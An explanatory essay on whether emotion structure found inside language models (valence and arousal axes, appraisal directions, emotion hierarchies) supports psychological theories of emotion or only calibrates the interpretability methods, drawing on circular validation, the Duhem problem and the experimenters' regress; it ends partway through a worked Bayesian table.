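# Circular validation: what it shows when structure found inside AI models resembles a disputed scientific theory

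## What does it mean to check a model's internals against a scientific theory?

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network rather than its outputs. They often find internal structure that resembles a theory from another science, and they report the resemblance as evidence that their method works, that the theory is right, or both. In April 2026, for example, researchers at the AI company Anthropic extracted directions for 171 emotion words from the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. These directions varied mainly along axes close to valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how activated or calm), the two axes of a well-known psychological model. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) calls the result a "sanity check" on the method.

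That claim is modest and probably fair. But scientists still dispute every theory of emotion, and a problem arises when people also treat a match with one of these theories as evidence for the theory. Understanding the problem requires knowing what the researchers measured and what the theories claim.

### From text to a map of emotions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer before it. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in space, and most of the methods below examine where those points lie.

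A probe is a simple tool for reading a chosen property off a model's activations. In the classic version, a researcher collects sentences whose property she already knows (past or present tense, say), records the activations at one layer, and trains a small classifier to predict the property from those activations alone. If the classifier succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information in readable form, but this doesn't show that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the many such studies published between 2016 and 2019 in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, and warn that researchers still need to think about what they can conclude from the mere presence of information.

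A probe can be simpler than a classifier. It can be a direction in activation space, found by subtracting the average activation on texts that lack a property from the average on texts that have it. Emotion vectors are differences of means of this kind. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion word. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories, starting at the fiftieth token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Then they subtracted the average over all the emotions, so the "afraid" vector represents how the afraid stories differ from emotional stories in general. To reduce noise, they also removed the directions along which activations vary most on emotionally neutral text. To use such a vector as a probe, one measures how far a new activation points along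 it.

The researchers now have 171 very long lists of numbers, which nobody can compare with a theory by eye. Three techniques help, and four emotions are enough to show how they work. The angles in this table come from *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (Russell, 1980), which places emotion words on a circle. The coordinates are calculated from the angles.

| Emotion | Angle on the circle | Valence | Arousal |
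|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 48.6° | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Tense | 92.8° | −0.05 | 1.00 |
| Sad | 207.5° | −0.89 | −0.46 |
| Calm | 316.2° | 0.72 | −0.69 |

Principal component analysis (PCA) starts from coordinates like these. It finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to the first that captures most of the remaining spread, and so on. With thousands of coordinates, researchers hope that the first two or three directions account for much of the variation. For the four points in the table, the first component runs at about 64 degrees and accounts for 60 percent of the variation, so it blends valence and arousal, with rather more arousal. Four different emotions would have given a different blend. The directions come without names, and the researcher names them by looking at which emotions sit at either end or by comparing the positions with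 human ratings.

Multidimensional scaling (MDS) starts from dissimilarities. Excited and tense are 0.75 apart on the circle, excited and sad are 1.97 apart, and there are four more such pairs. From these six distances alone, MDS places four points on a flat map so that the distances between them match. The map may be rotated or mirrored, because neither changes the distances. With real data no flat map fits perfectly, and a number called stress measures the misfit. Researchers usually add dimensions until another one would reduce the stress only slightly.

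The third technique, which neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis, correlates two tables of dissimilarities directly, without a map. It is useful because the tables can come from quite different sources, such as a brain scan and a questionnaire, as long as both cover the same items. Sofroniew and colleagues used it to compare one layer of their model with another. The six distances on Russell's circle are 0.75, 1.97, 1.44, 1.68, 1.86 and 1.63. If the dissimilarities inside some model, for the same pairs in the same order, were 0.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0, the correlation between the two lists would be 0.94. Without the first pair, excited and tense, it would be only 0.68, so with this few emotions one close pair can greatly raise the correlation.

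### What the theories of emotion predict

Basic-emotion theory holds that a few emotions, usually fear, anger, joy, sadness, surprise and disgust, are distinct biological kinds. In *What Is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic*, Ekman and Cordaro (2011) describe them as discrete, automatic responses that life experience can shape. They say each emotion word denotes a family of related states that share at least 12 characteristics, which distinguish them from other families. Elsewhere Ekman listed characteristics such as rapid onset, short duration, presence in other primates, and universal signals such as facial expressions. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* (Celeghin, Diano and colleagues, 2017) quotes him as writing that "there must be *unique* physiological patterns for each emotion". The theory therefore predicts that measurements of fear should resemble one another and differ from measurements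 of anger.

Dimensional theory doesn't draw boundaries between emotions. Russell proposed that feelings fall on a circle, the circumplex, with a horizontal axis from displeasure to pleasure and a vertical axis from sleepiness to arousal. Most of his colleagues at the time treated emotions as six to twelve independent scales, such as sadness, anxiety, anger and elation. If he is right, opposites such as excitement and depression should sit 180 degrees apart, and emotion words should spread around the circle instead of bunching near the axes.

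Russell tested this with much the same routine that later work on AI models follows. Thirty-six students arranged eight emotion categories around a circle. Russell turned each arrangement into a table of distances and correlated it with the table his theory predicted. The correlations ranged from .19 to 1.00, with a median of .80, and ten students produced the predicted order exactly. Another 34 students, who had never enrolled in a psychology course, sorted 28 emotion words into piles by similarity. MDS on their piles gave a stress of .288 for one dimension, .073 for two and .053 for three, so a third dimension added little, and the words again formed a circle. Finally, 343 students rated how well each word described their own feelings that day. PCA on those ratings also produced a circle, although the first two components accounted for only 45.8 percent of the variance.

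Appraisal theorists think two axes leave out much of what matters about emotion. For them, an emotion arises from how a person evaluates a situation: whether it is pleasant, how certain the outcome is, who caused it, and whether they can cope. Klaus Scherer treats emotion as the product of a sequence of such checks. Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth asked people to recall emotional episodes and rate them, and in 1985 reported six dimensions of appraisal, including pleasantness. Fear and anger are close together on Russell's circle because both are unpleasant and activated, but they are far apart on an appraisal account because anger usually involves somebody to blame and fear involves uncertainty about what will happen next. Appraisal theory therefore predicts specific additional axes to look for.

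According to constructionist theory, whose leading proponent is Lisa Feldman Barrett, emotions have no signatures. Barrett (2013) argues that the instances of an emotion category share no essence and arise from general-purpose systems, which are not specific to emotion, thought or perception. In one version, summarized by Celeghin and colleagues, the brain builds each episode from core affect (a representation of raw bodily sensation) and categorization that draws on past experience and language. "Fear" is then a learned concept covering varied episodes, so we should expect wide variation within each emotion category and considerable overlap between categories. Critics sometimes take this to mean that emotion categories are arbitrary, a reading that *Misconceptions about Psychological Construction Theories* (2015) rejects.

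One large set of results fits none of these views neatly. Cowen and Keltner (2017), in *Self-report captures 27 distinct categories of emotion bridged by continuous gradients*, collected people's reports of what they felt while watching 2,185 short videos. They found 27 distinct varieties of reported emotion with gradual boundaries between them, so that anxiety shades into fear, fear into horror, and horror into disgust. Labels such as "amusement" also captured the reports better than valence and arousal did.

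In *Clarifying the Conceptualization, Dimensionality, and Structure of Emotion*, Cowen and Keltner (2018) argued that the old debate between categories and dimensions conflates separate questions: how many kinds of emotional response there are, whether they cluster or blend, and which concepts describe them best. Barrett and others had objected that the statistical method was confirmatory, and so liable to return the categories that the researchers had put in. Cowen and Keltner answered, correctly, that the method estimates the number of dimensions from the data. But the participants whose judgments yielded the 27 varieties of emotion chose from 34 categories that the researchers had supplied, so the analysis could not have found more than 34 dimensions, or any that the list had no word for.

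### What psychologists dispute, and what nearly all accept

The dispute is not close to ending. In 2025, van Heijst and colleagues tried to reconcile the two main camps by using basic-emotion theory to explain bodily states and constructionism to explain the feelings that follow them. Barrett, Atzil and colleagues (2025) rejected this in *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, calling the theories "intrinsically irreconcilable" and saying that the two require different methods of evaluation. If Barrett and colleagues are right about the methods, rival theorists will not agree on which results count.

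Brain imaging studies of emotion illustrate the problem. Celeghin and colleagues, who defend the theory of basic emotions, describe several large pooled analyses that produced similar results but led researchers to opposite conclusions. In one, each emotion went with a characteristic pattern of activity across many brain regions. The researchers still took this as evidence against basic emotions because the patterns partly overlapped.

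Almost everyone accepts the narrower claim that valence and arousal turn up when people rate emotion words, sort them or report their moods. *Assessments of Acoustic Environments by Emotions* notes that the two dimensions emerge consistently in self-reports, and *Emotional responses to art in situ and on screen* finds them reliable in most of the fields where they have been studied, from music to consumer research. Valence is the more robust of the two. *Towards a Psychological Construct of Being Moved* used multidimensional scaling to map emotion terms and checked the map's axes against published word ratings. The fit was .991 for valence and only .432 for arousal. Researchers also disagree somewhat about the labels. *Ousiometrics* argues that power and danger are better axes for the meaning of words, though it finds general agreement with Russell's circle. Russell had already pointed out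 that rotating his axes by 45 degrees, to excitement–depression and distress–contentment, describes the same circle equally well.

The rival theories can all accept that emotions vary in valence and arousal. Constructionists treat core affect as an ingredient of emotion. Basic-emotion theorists can hold that fear and anger are biologically distinct and still accept that both feel bad. Appraisal theorists include pleasantness among their appraisal dimensions. So when a model's emotion vectors line up with valence and arousal, they match the one thing the rival theories have in common.

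### Human emotion, human talk, and the model

A theory's target, meaning what it is about, also matters. A theory of emotion may describe human emotion itself, meaning what happens in people's bodies, brains and experience. It may describe how people talk about and judge emotion, such as which words they treat as similar. Or someone may borrow it to describe an AI model. Evidence about one of these targets doesn't necessarily bear on the others.

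Russell recognized that most of his procedures asked people about words, and only the last asked them how they felt. Psychologists generally assumed that judgments about words reveal only what the words mean, while self-reports reveal the structure of experience, but he had found the same circle in both. A similar match had already caused a dispute in personality research, where the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade concluded that the structure in people's self-ratings came mainly from their concepts and not from the world. Russell instead argued that to experience an emotion, a person must first interpret her own state, using the same concepts she applies to other people's faces and words. The circle would then describe both the concepts and the experience.

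This hypothesis about the mind is ingenious and may be correct, but it is a substantial one, and without it the circle might describe little more than a vocabulary. Russell later narrowed the model's scope to core affect, the background sense of feeling good or bad, activated or calm. *Synthetic Emotions and the Illusion of Measurement* makes the skeptical case that people who fill in a questionnaire draw on semantic memory, their general knowledge about the world and themselves, and may report how they think they feel.

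A circle among the emotion vectors is first a fact about the model. It also suggests that the model has learned something about how people talk about emotion, because the model was trained on human writing and the comparison is with human ratings of words. A conclusion about human emotion itself requires a further premise, such as Russell's. Sofroniew and colleagues do not try to draw that conclusion. They say that emotions in the model may work quite differently from human ones, and they expect that a simple embedding model, which only assigns each word or text a list of numbers, might show similar structure when given the emotion words alone.

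### Calibration and circular validation

It is reasonable to test an instrument where the answer is already known. The maker of a new thermometer puts it in melting ice, and if it reads 4 degrees Celsius, she adjusts the thermometer rather than revising the melting point of ice. This calibration works because people have reasons to accept the standard that do not depend on the new instrument, and because a correct reading is evidence only about the thermometer's accuracy, not about the melting point of ice.

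Circular validation means using a theory to validate a method, and that method's result as evidence for the theory. Suppose a laboratory says its emotion vectors are trustworthy because they reproduce the circumplex. A psychologist later cites this finding as new evidence that human emotion really is two-dimensional, since the same structure appears even in a neural network. Either step might be acceptable on its own, but together they count the same agreement twice, first as a reason to trust the method and then as evidence for the theory. The mistake is hard to catch because it is split across two papers, and neither researcher's argument is circular by itself.

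One way to tell whether a check calibrates the method or tests the theory is to ask which of them researchers would have blamed if the match had failed. Had valence been missing from the emotion vectors, the researchers at Anthropic would presumably have suspected the vectors. They would have been right to, because the evidence that valence structures people's ratings is far too strong for one language model to overturn, so their check was a calibration. Researchers who would have blamed the method for a mismatch cannot count a match as support for the theory, because their check never put the theory at risk.

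Suppose the standard had been basic-emotion theory, and the vectors had fallen into six clear clusters. Psychologists disagree about whether a sound instrument should find six clusters in people or in their language, so the presence or absence of those clusters would not have shown whether the vectors were sound.

The Anthropic comparison is easier to defend because its standard is a pattern in human ratings that nearly everyone accepts. It would lose that advantage if the standard became the theory Russell built to explain the pattern. Writers switch between the two without noticing, partly because both are called the "circumplex".

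## Which theory of emotion do language models appear to match?

The match with valence and arousal is one of several that researchers have reported since 2025. Teams working on similar language models, and sometimes on the same one, have also found agreement with appraisal theory, a hierarchy of emotion categories, and constructionism. These theories contradict one another about human emotion, so either some of the reported matches are mistaken or a match is easier to find than one might think.

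### Two axes and what they leave out

Sofroniew and colleagues derived their 171 emotion vectors from 205,200 stories and took most of their measurements about two-thirds of the way through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. To reduce noise, they removed the directions that accounted for half of the variance in emotionally neutral text, but their main findings also held without this step.

They then ran PCA on the 171 cleaned vectors. The first component explains 26 percent of the variance and runs from fear, sadness and anger at one end to joy and contentment at the other. The second explains 15 percent and separates serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. The researchers compared both components with human ratings that Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, which share 45 words with their own list. Across those 45 words, the first component correlates at 0.81 with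 ratings of pleasure, and the second correlates at 0.66 with ratings of arousal.

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one measure that the other accounts for. Human valence ratings therefore account for about 66 percent of the variation along the first component, while arousal ratings account for only about 44 percent along the second, leaving more than half unexplained by those ratings. Sofroniew and colleagues note that arousal corresponds to a mixture of the second and third components, in proportions that vary with the layer.

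Together the two components explain 41 percent of the variance, leaving about 59 percent unexplained. This doesn't undermine the match, because the larger component alone explains 26 percent, whereas each would explain only about 0.6 percent if the 171 vectors spread out equally in every direction open to them. But since the rival theories all accept valence and arousal, any evidence that favors one over another probably lies in the remaining 59 percent. That remainder might contain the difference between blaming someone and dreading an uncertain outcome, as appraisal theorists would hope, or boundaries between emotion categories, or just storytelling habits.

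Sofroniew and colleagues also sorted the same vectors into ten clusters with k-means, an algorithm that lets the researcher choose the number of clusters. The results included recognizable families, such as joy with excitement and elation, sadness with grief and melancholy, and anger with hostility and frustration. A discrete-emotion theorist could cite these clusters as readily as a dimensional theorist could cite the axes. Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that either result supports a theory, and they say they do not find the geometry "particularly surprising".

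### A replication that keeps valence and doubts arousal

In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. He used the base version, which was trained to predict text but not further trained as an assistant. The original stories were not public, so he had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set to the same design and recorded Gemma's activations as it processed them. The first two components explained 26.7 and 13.4 percent of the variance, close to the original shares. On the same 45 words, the correlations were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. These figures are imprecise because the sample of words is so small. The 95 percent interval for valence runs from 0.54 to 0.85, so the difference between 0.72 and the original 0.81 may be due to chance.

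The result for arousal almost exactly matched the one in Claude, but Hollowell does not count it as replicated. He required each axis to hold up with shorter lists of emotions and at different depths in the model. Valence met both requirements, but arousal met neither. It no longer lined up with the second component when he recomputed the components from the 45 shared words alone, and its correlation with that component changed sign between layers. With one sign convention held throughout, the correlation was −0.28 at layer 10, +0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26. It became stable and positive only from layer 27 of 46.

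This standard is strict, but it suits the claim. If arousal were one of the basic axes along which a model arranges emotions, it should appear whichever words are used. A reader could reasonably call Hollowell's correlation of 0.67 a successful replication of the original study's 0.66, but it was reproduced at one layer with one long list of words.

Hollowell also found that about a third of the cluster assignments changed with the algorithm's random starting point, although the core families of joy, anger and fear held together well. The third component explained 11.6 percent of the variance, nearly as much as the second. The 1977 ratings include a third dimension, dominance (how much in control a person feels), which neither study compared with the model. The replication is also limited because Claude wrote the stories in both studies. Hollowell therefore says that he measured how Gemma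 represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, had already found valence and arousal in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B with a different method. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of separate features that are usually easier to interpret than single neurons. For each of 26 emotions, in English and in Chinese, they gathered the features that respond to words people associate with it. They then compressed the result to three dimensions, each of which correlated with both valence and arousal. The compression method used the emotion labels as a guide, so the activations alone would not have yielded these dimensions. The title also goes well beyond the evidence, which concerns how models and people arrange and rate words.

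### Appraisals in the middle layers

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) starts from appraisal theory. The researchers used 6,800 short accounts of emotional events, whose writers had chosen the emotion from a list of 13 and rated the event on 23 appraisals, such as how pleasant it was and whether they or somebody else had caused it. They asked ten models to name the emotion in each account and kept only the accounts on which the model agreed with the writer. This makes sense for studying how a model arrives at a right answer, but it discards the cases where the model and people disagree, in which a theory of human emotion would have been most likely to fail.

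Tak and colleagues first trained probes at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers, probe accuracy rose until about layer 10 and then leveled off. Next they used activation patching. They copied some of the model's activations from a run on one account into a run on a second account with a different emotion. If the model then named the first account's emotion, the copied activations mattered to the answer. Patching the attention units, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens, worked mainly around layers 9 to 11. All ten models had a comparable band of middle layers. A control task with similar syntax but no emotion depended on the final layers instead. The researchers call this functional localization, a term from neuroscience.

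To connect these results to appraisal theory, the researchers trained a separate probe for each appraisal and measured the angle between its direction and each emotion's direction. The pairings were psychologically plausible at every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. When the researchers then pushed the activations along an appraisal direction, the model's answers shifted as the theory would predict.

The pairings are weaker evidence than they look, because the same people supplied both the emotion labels and the appraisal labels. In their accounts, anger goes with blaming someone else. Linear probes trained on correlated labels tend to point in similar directions, whether or not the model uses blame to infer that a person is angry. Also, one of the two appraisals that the researchers compared with emotions across the layers was pleasantness, which is another name for valence, and the theories all include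 valence.

Appraisal and emotion directions aligned most strongly in the early layers and hardly at all by the last. Yet the appraisal probes worked poorly in those early layers and well in the late ones. Tak and colleagues suggest that emotion builds on appraisals in the early layers and that the two then separate. That is possible, but it is hard to see how directions from poor probes can support the idea. Tak and colleagues also say that appraisals may only be correlated with emotions inside the model, or may even follow from them.

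### A family tree of emotion words

*Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (Okawa, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares models with an emotion wheel that Phillip Shaver and colleagues published in 1987. The wheel groups 135 emotion words under a few broad headings, such as joy, anger and fear.

Their main analysis uses the model's output probabilities rather than its activations. The researchers had GPT-4o write 5,000 sentences, added "The emotion in this sentence is" after each one, and recorded the probability that a Llama model gave to each of the 135 emotion words as the next word. For every pair of emotions, they multiplied the two probabilities for each sentence and added up the products. The total is high when the model gives both words a high probability after the same sentences.

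A rule then turns these totals into a tree. Suppose the totals for "optimism" with all the emotion words add up to 10, including 6 from its pairing with "joy", and the totals for "joy" add up to 60. The pairing makes up 60 percent of optimism's total but only 10 percent of joy's. If 60 percent is above a chosen threshold, the rule places optimism under joy.

Under this rule, which of two words goes on top depends only on which one the model gives the larger total across all the sentences, a consequence that Okawa and colleagues do not discuss. Both percentages have the same numerator, 6, so joy's share of optimism is the larger one whenever joy has the larger total. The rule therefore measures how common a word is rather than how general it is, though the tree may well come out right because broad terms are often common.

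GPT-2, a much older and smaller model, produced no meaningful tree, which shows that the method doesn't automatically create one. Llama 3.1 produced larger and deeper trees as its size rose from 8 to 70 to 405 billion parameters, but the 70-billion-parameter model matched the wheel best. The correlation between the groupings in each tree and distances on the wheel was 0.38 for the smallest model, 0.64 for the middle one and 0.51 for the largest.

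Okawa and colleagues also clustered the models' internal representations, and the resulting groups diverged from established psychological frameworks. They took this as a sign that their tree gives a more accurate picture than clustering does, which treats agreement with the theory as evidence for the method. The divergence could also mean that the models don't organize emotion internally the way the wheel does. The paper tentatively suggests that the deeper levels of the trees may help psychologists understand emotion better. Anyone who acted on that suggestion would be extending the theory with a method validated by that same theory, which is circular validation within a single paper.

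To check their method, the researchers applied the same algorithm to 126 words from a wine aroma wheel, a standard vocabulary for tasters, and Llama 405B yielded clusters that agreed with the wheel's categories. This is evidence that the method generalizes, as they say, but nobody would conclude from it that the human sense of smell is organized like the wheel. The algorithm recovers how a vocabulary is organized, and the emotion result should be read the same way until someone gives a reason to conclude more.

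### Emotion in most of the neurons

*Emotions Where Art Thou* (Reichman, Avsian and Heck, 2025) is the source of the constructionist match. The researchers took neutral sentences that had versions in several emotions, averaged the activations over each sentence, and looked for the main directions of variation, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B. They read the first direction as valence, the second as dominance, the third as approach versus avoidance, and the fourth, with some hesitation, as arousal.

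Reichman and colleagues named these axes by looking at the order of the emotions along them, without comparing them with human ratings. Their set had only nine categories, including "neutral", and more than one name will fit an ordering that short. For example, happiness and surprise lie at one end of both the first and the second component, and fear lies at the other end of both. They call the likeness to psychological constructs a surface resemblance, which seems right.

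Their constructionist reading rests on a separate analysis of individual neurons. They recorded each neuron's highest activation on each text and measured how well it separated texts with one emotion from all the others. For sadness, the score is the chance that a random sad text gives a higher value than a random text that is not sad. A neuron met the threshold for an emotion if it scored above 0.9. On average across six basic emotions, 75 percent of the neurons in a layer met the threshold, ranging from 48 percent for fear to 98 percent for sadness. The average was about the same in the first layer as in the last. From this, the researchers conclude that emotional content is spread across neurons and layers that serve many purposes, which they say supports "a constructionist-style interpretation".

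These percentages are hard to reconcile with the measure as the researchers describe it. A neuron gives each text one number. If sad texts score higher than nearly all the others, few other emotions can do the same. With nine equally common categories, at most two can pass on the same neuron, but the reported averages imply that about seven do. Perhaps some categories were far more common than others in the sample, or the researchers compared each emotion with something other than all the rest. Either would change what "selective" means here.

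Even if the numbers are correct, they support constructionism only weakly, because a widespread system need not be a general-purpose one. Showing that a neuron is general-purpose would require finding it active in tasks unrelated to emotion, and this analysis compared emotions only with one another. If the activity of nearly every neuron did distinguish sadness from the other emotions, a basic-emotion theorist might say that sadness has a signature that extends across the whole model. The high rate in the first layer probably arises because neurons there respond to particular words, since the model has done very little to combine words by that point.

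### Localized or distributed?

Tak and colleagues say that emotion processing is localized, and Reichman and colleagues say that emotion is distributed. The difference is mostly in what the two groups mean, but their claims look contradictory because both groups studied Llama 3.1 8B, one in its instruction-tuned version and the other mainly in its base version.

Tak and colleagues tested at which layers replacing the activations changes the model's answer, while Reichman and colleagues examined how many neurons the emotion can be read from. An emotion could be readable throughout a model even if only a small part of the model determines the answer. The probing results of Tak and colleagues fit this explanation, since emotion stays readable in the later layers, where replacing the attention units' activations no longer has much effect.

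The comparison with the brain adds to the confusion because neuroscientists use "localized" to refer to a place. A language model processes every token through every layer in a fixed order, so "layers 9 to 11" refers to a stage of processing at least as much as a place. The relevant activity within those layers could involve a handful of neurons or thousands, and patching whole units does not show which.

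Describing emotion in a model as "localized" or "distributed" also doesn't show which theory the model matches. Appraisal theorists have no particular reason to expect emotion to be confined to a narrow band of layers. Basic-emotion theorists, who are supposed to favor localization, already accept that an emotion may appear in the brain as a characteristic pattern across many regions.

### Which results conflict?

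| Study | Model | Method | Theory matched | What the authors infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PCA and clustering of 171 emotion vectors | Dimensional | The vectors encode meaningful emotional structure |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base version | The same, with new stories | Dimensional, with only valence secure | The structure is present after pretraining, outside the Claude family |
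| Wu and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B | Sparse autoencoder features | Dimensional | Models represent emotion in language much as people do |
| Tak and colleagues | Ten models, with most detail on Llama 3.2 1B | Probes and activation patching | Appraisal | Middle layers process emotion, in a psychologically plausible way |
| Okawa and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, 70B and 405B | Tree built from next-word probabilities | Hierarchy of categories | Larger models organize emotions in richer, more human-like hierarchies |
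| Reichman and colleagues | Mainly Llama 3.1 8B | Component analysis and neuron selectivity | Constructionist, with dimensional axes | Emotion is distributed across neurons and layers |

Most of the results in this table could be true together, partly because the theories conflict in their strong claims and each team confirmed something much weaker than the theory it named. Appraisal theorists hold that appraisals produce emotions, but the angles between probes show only that the two are associated. Constructionists deny that emotions have signatures, but the neuron counts show at most that emotional information is widespread.

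Newer work shows how dimensions and categories can coexist in the same activations. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) ran 36,308 Reddit comments with 28 emotion labels through seven models, including Llama 3.1 8B. When they clustered the activations without using the labels, the clearest division in every model was into two groups, which largely separated positive from negative. The activations also contained structure beyond valence. Comments from the same broad family, such as fear and nervousness, shared a cluster about twice as often as comments from different families. Probes could recover the 28 labels moderately well, and the average positions of the labels spread over roughly 8 to 12 dimensions. The same activations could therefore give some support to two groups, seven families or 28 categories, depending on which a researcher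 looked for.

Iyer and colleagues therefore ask anyone who says that a model "represents" an emotion to specify whether they mean information that a probe can decode, the arrangement of the activations found without labels, or information that the model uses. The studies in the table differ in this respect. The axes in Claude and Gemma describe an arrangement, the patching results concern use, and the neuron counts concern decoding.

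Two disagreements remain. One is whether clusters in Llama's internal representations follow psychologists' families of emotions. Okawa and colleagues found that they did not, while Iyer and colleagues found that they did, to a degree. The clustering algorithm may explain the difference. Iyer and colleagues used k-means, and the match became weaker and less consistent when they tried a hierarchical method, the kind Okawa and colleagues had used.

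The other disagreement is about the second axis. It is arousal in Claude and, with reservations, in Gemma, but Reichman and colleagues read it as dominance in Llama and put arousal fourth. The dominance reading is less secure because it came from nine categories and no ratings. The arousal reading is not very secure either, since Hollowell attributes another team's failure to find an arousal axis to that team's shorter list of emotions. Nobody has yet compared the components from the 171-word studies with human ratings of dominance.

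None of the six studies in the table compared how well different theories of emotion fit the same activations. Each team started with one theory, or with ratings based on one, and looked for a match. A direct comparison would not be difficult, because Hollowell has released his 171 vectors. Anyone who collects appraisal and dominance ratings for the same words can test which better predicts the variance that valence and arousal don't explain.

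## Does a match support the theory, the method or neither?

Even that comparison would test more than appraisal theory. To predict what the 171 vectors should look like, a researcher must assume that the stories convey the intended emotions, that subtracting the average leaves what is specific to each emotion, that the chosen layer is a sensible place to look, and that the human ratings measure what they are labeled as measuring. If the prediction fails, the error could be in any of these assumptions rather than in the theory. A match would support the assumptions as well as the theory, and it isn't obvious how much it would support each.

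### No theory faces a test alone

Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the French physicist Pierre Duhem. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, he argued that an experiment can never refute a single hypothesis, only the whole group of hypotheses behind the prediction. One of his examples is Newton's theory that light consists of tiny projectiles. Together with several other assumptions, it implies that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that light travels more slowly in water. Duhem argued that this revealed an error somewhere in Newton's optics without showing where. Physicists who wanted to keep the projectiles could have changed another assumption instead. The result also didn't prove the rival wave theory, because nobody can list every possible theory of light and eliminate all but one.

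Duhem also noticed that sciences differ in where their instruments come from. A physiologist who uses a thermometer relies on physics, which her experiment doesn't test. A physicist who tests a theory of physics has to trust other parts of physics, and sometimes parts of the theory being tested. Duhem thought this difference had little logical importance, but it matters a lot for circularity, because the physiologist's assumptions have support that doesn't depend on her result. Researchers who compare language models with theories of emotion are somewhere in between. Averaging and subtracting activations doesn't depend on psychology, but the word lists, ratings and appraisal labels come from psychologists, who often collected them with a particular theory in mind.

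### Judging an instrument by its results

The difficulty is worse when nobody knows whether the instrument works. The sociologist Harry Collins described such a case in his book *Changing Order* (1985). In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminum bars, which should vibrate when a wave passes. His detection rate was about a thousand times what physicists expected from general relativity, and six other experiments found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or the other detectors were not good enough. To judge which detectors were good, physicists needed to know the correct result, which they could learn only from a good detector. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

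He argued that no formal criterion could break the circle and that physicists escaped it by negotiating. When he asked them why they trusted one experiment over another, they mentioned the experimenter's reputation, the prestige of his university and his nationality. Feiten, in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, objects that physicists may use such criteria even when scientific ones are available.

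Allan Franklin, a philosopher and historian of physics, thinks there were scientific criteria for preferring the critics' results to Weber's. Franklin (2010) recounts in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos* that the critics fed pulses of known energy into their own detectors and detected them, while Weber's method of analysis missed such pulses. The critics also applied his method to their own data and still found no waves. Weber admitted to a programming error that had produced false coincidences between his two detectors, and he had reported coincidences between recordings made four hours apart. None of these reasons depends on knowing beforehand whether detectable gravitational waves reach the Earth.

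Collins answered that calibration need not have settled the matter, because one could dispute whether an artificial pulse affects a bar as a gravitational wave would. He is right that calibration requires such an assumption, and he denies having argued that Weber's critics were irrational. But whether a pulse can stand in for a wave is a much narrower question than whether Weber had found gravitational waves, and physicists can investigate it separately. Boyd, in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics*, argues that useful calibration relies on a signal other than the one the experiment is designed to detect. The regress then ends in tentative assumptions that scientists may have to revise in light of later results.

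Requiring complete separation between calibration and measurement may be too strict. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, finds that the two are closely intertwined at the collider, but he doesn't think this leaves them open to Collins's argument.

Collins's objection applies rather well to emotion vectors. Suppose a laboratory checks its vectors against valence, the scale from unpleasant to pleasant, and then uses them to study the difference between fear and anger. The check was sound, but a method could place every word correctly on that scale and still confuse fear with anger, because both are unpleasant. Valence is a good substitute signal only if methods that recover it also tend to recover finer distinctions.

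Physicists often take agreement with theory as the sign that an apparatus works, sometimes wisely and sometimes not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) includes an example of each. Giacomo Morpurgo was searching for particles with a fraction of the electron's charge, and his apparatus at first gave charges of every size. When he moved its plates farther apart, he obtained only whole multiples of the electron's charge and concluded that the apparatus now worked. Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured a magnetic property of the electron and stopped looking for errors when they obtained 1, the value their model predicted. Other physicists repeated the measurement and eventually settled on a different value.

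Morpurgo had good reason to blame his apparatus, because experiments since Robert Millikan's had strongly supported the view that charge comes in whole units. Einstein and de Haas had only their own model to guide them. They stopped looking for errors as soon as their result agreed with it, which made them more likely to miss an error that had produced the match.

### The probabilities

Probability theory can be used to calculate how much a match supports the theory and how much it supports the method. Let T be the claim that the theory is true and M the claim that the method is reliable. Suppose that T and M are independent and each has a probability of 0.5 before the study. If both are true, the predicted match appears with probability 0.9. If M is true but T is false, that probability is 0.1. If M is false, it is *a*, the artifact rate, whether or not T is true.

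The four combinations of T and M each start at 0.25. Multiplying each by the chance that it produces a match gives:

- theory true, method reliable: 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225
- theory false, method reliable: 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025
- theory true, method unreliable: 0.25*a*
- theory false, method unreliable: 0.25*a*

The total, 0.25 + 0.5*a*, is the overall probability of a match. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, then divides the entries in which a claim is true by this total:

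P(T given match) = (0.225 + 0.25*a*) / (0.25 + 0.5*a*)

P(M given match) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5*a*)

| Artifact rate | Theory true, after a match | Method reliable, after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
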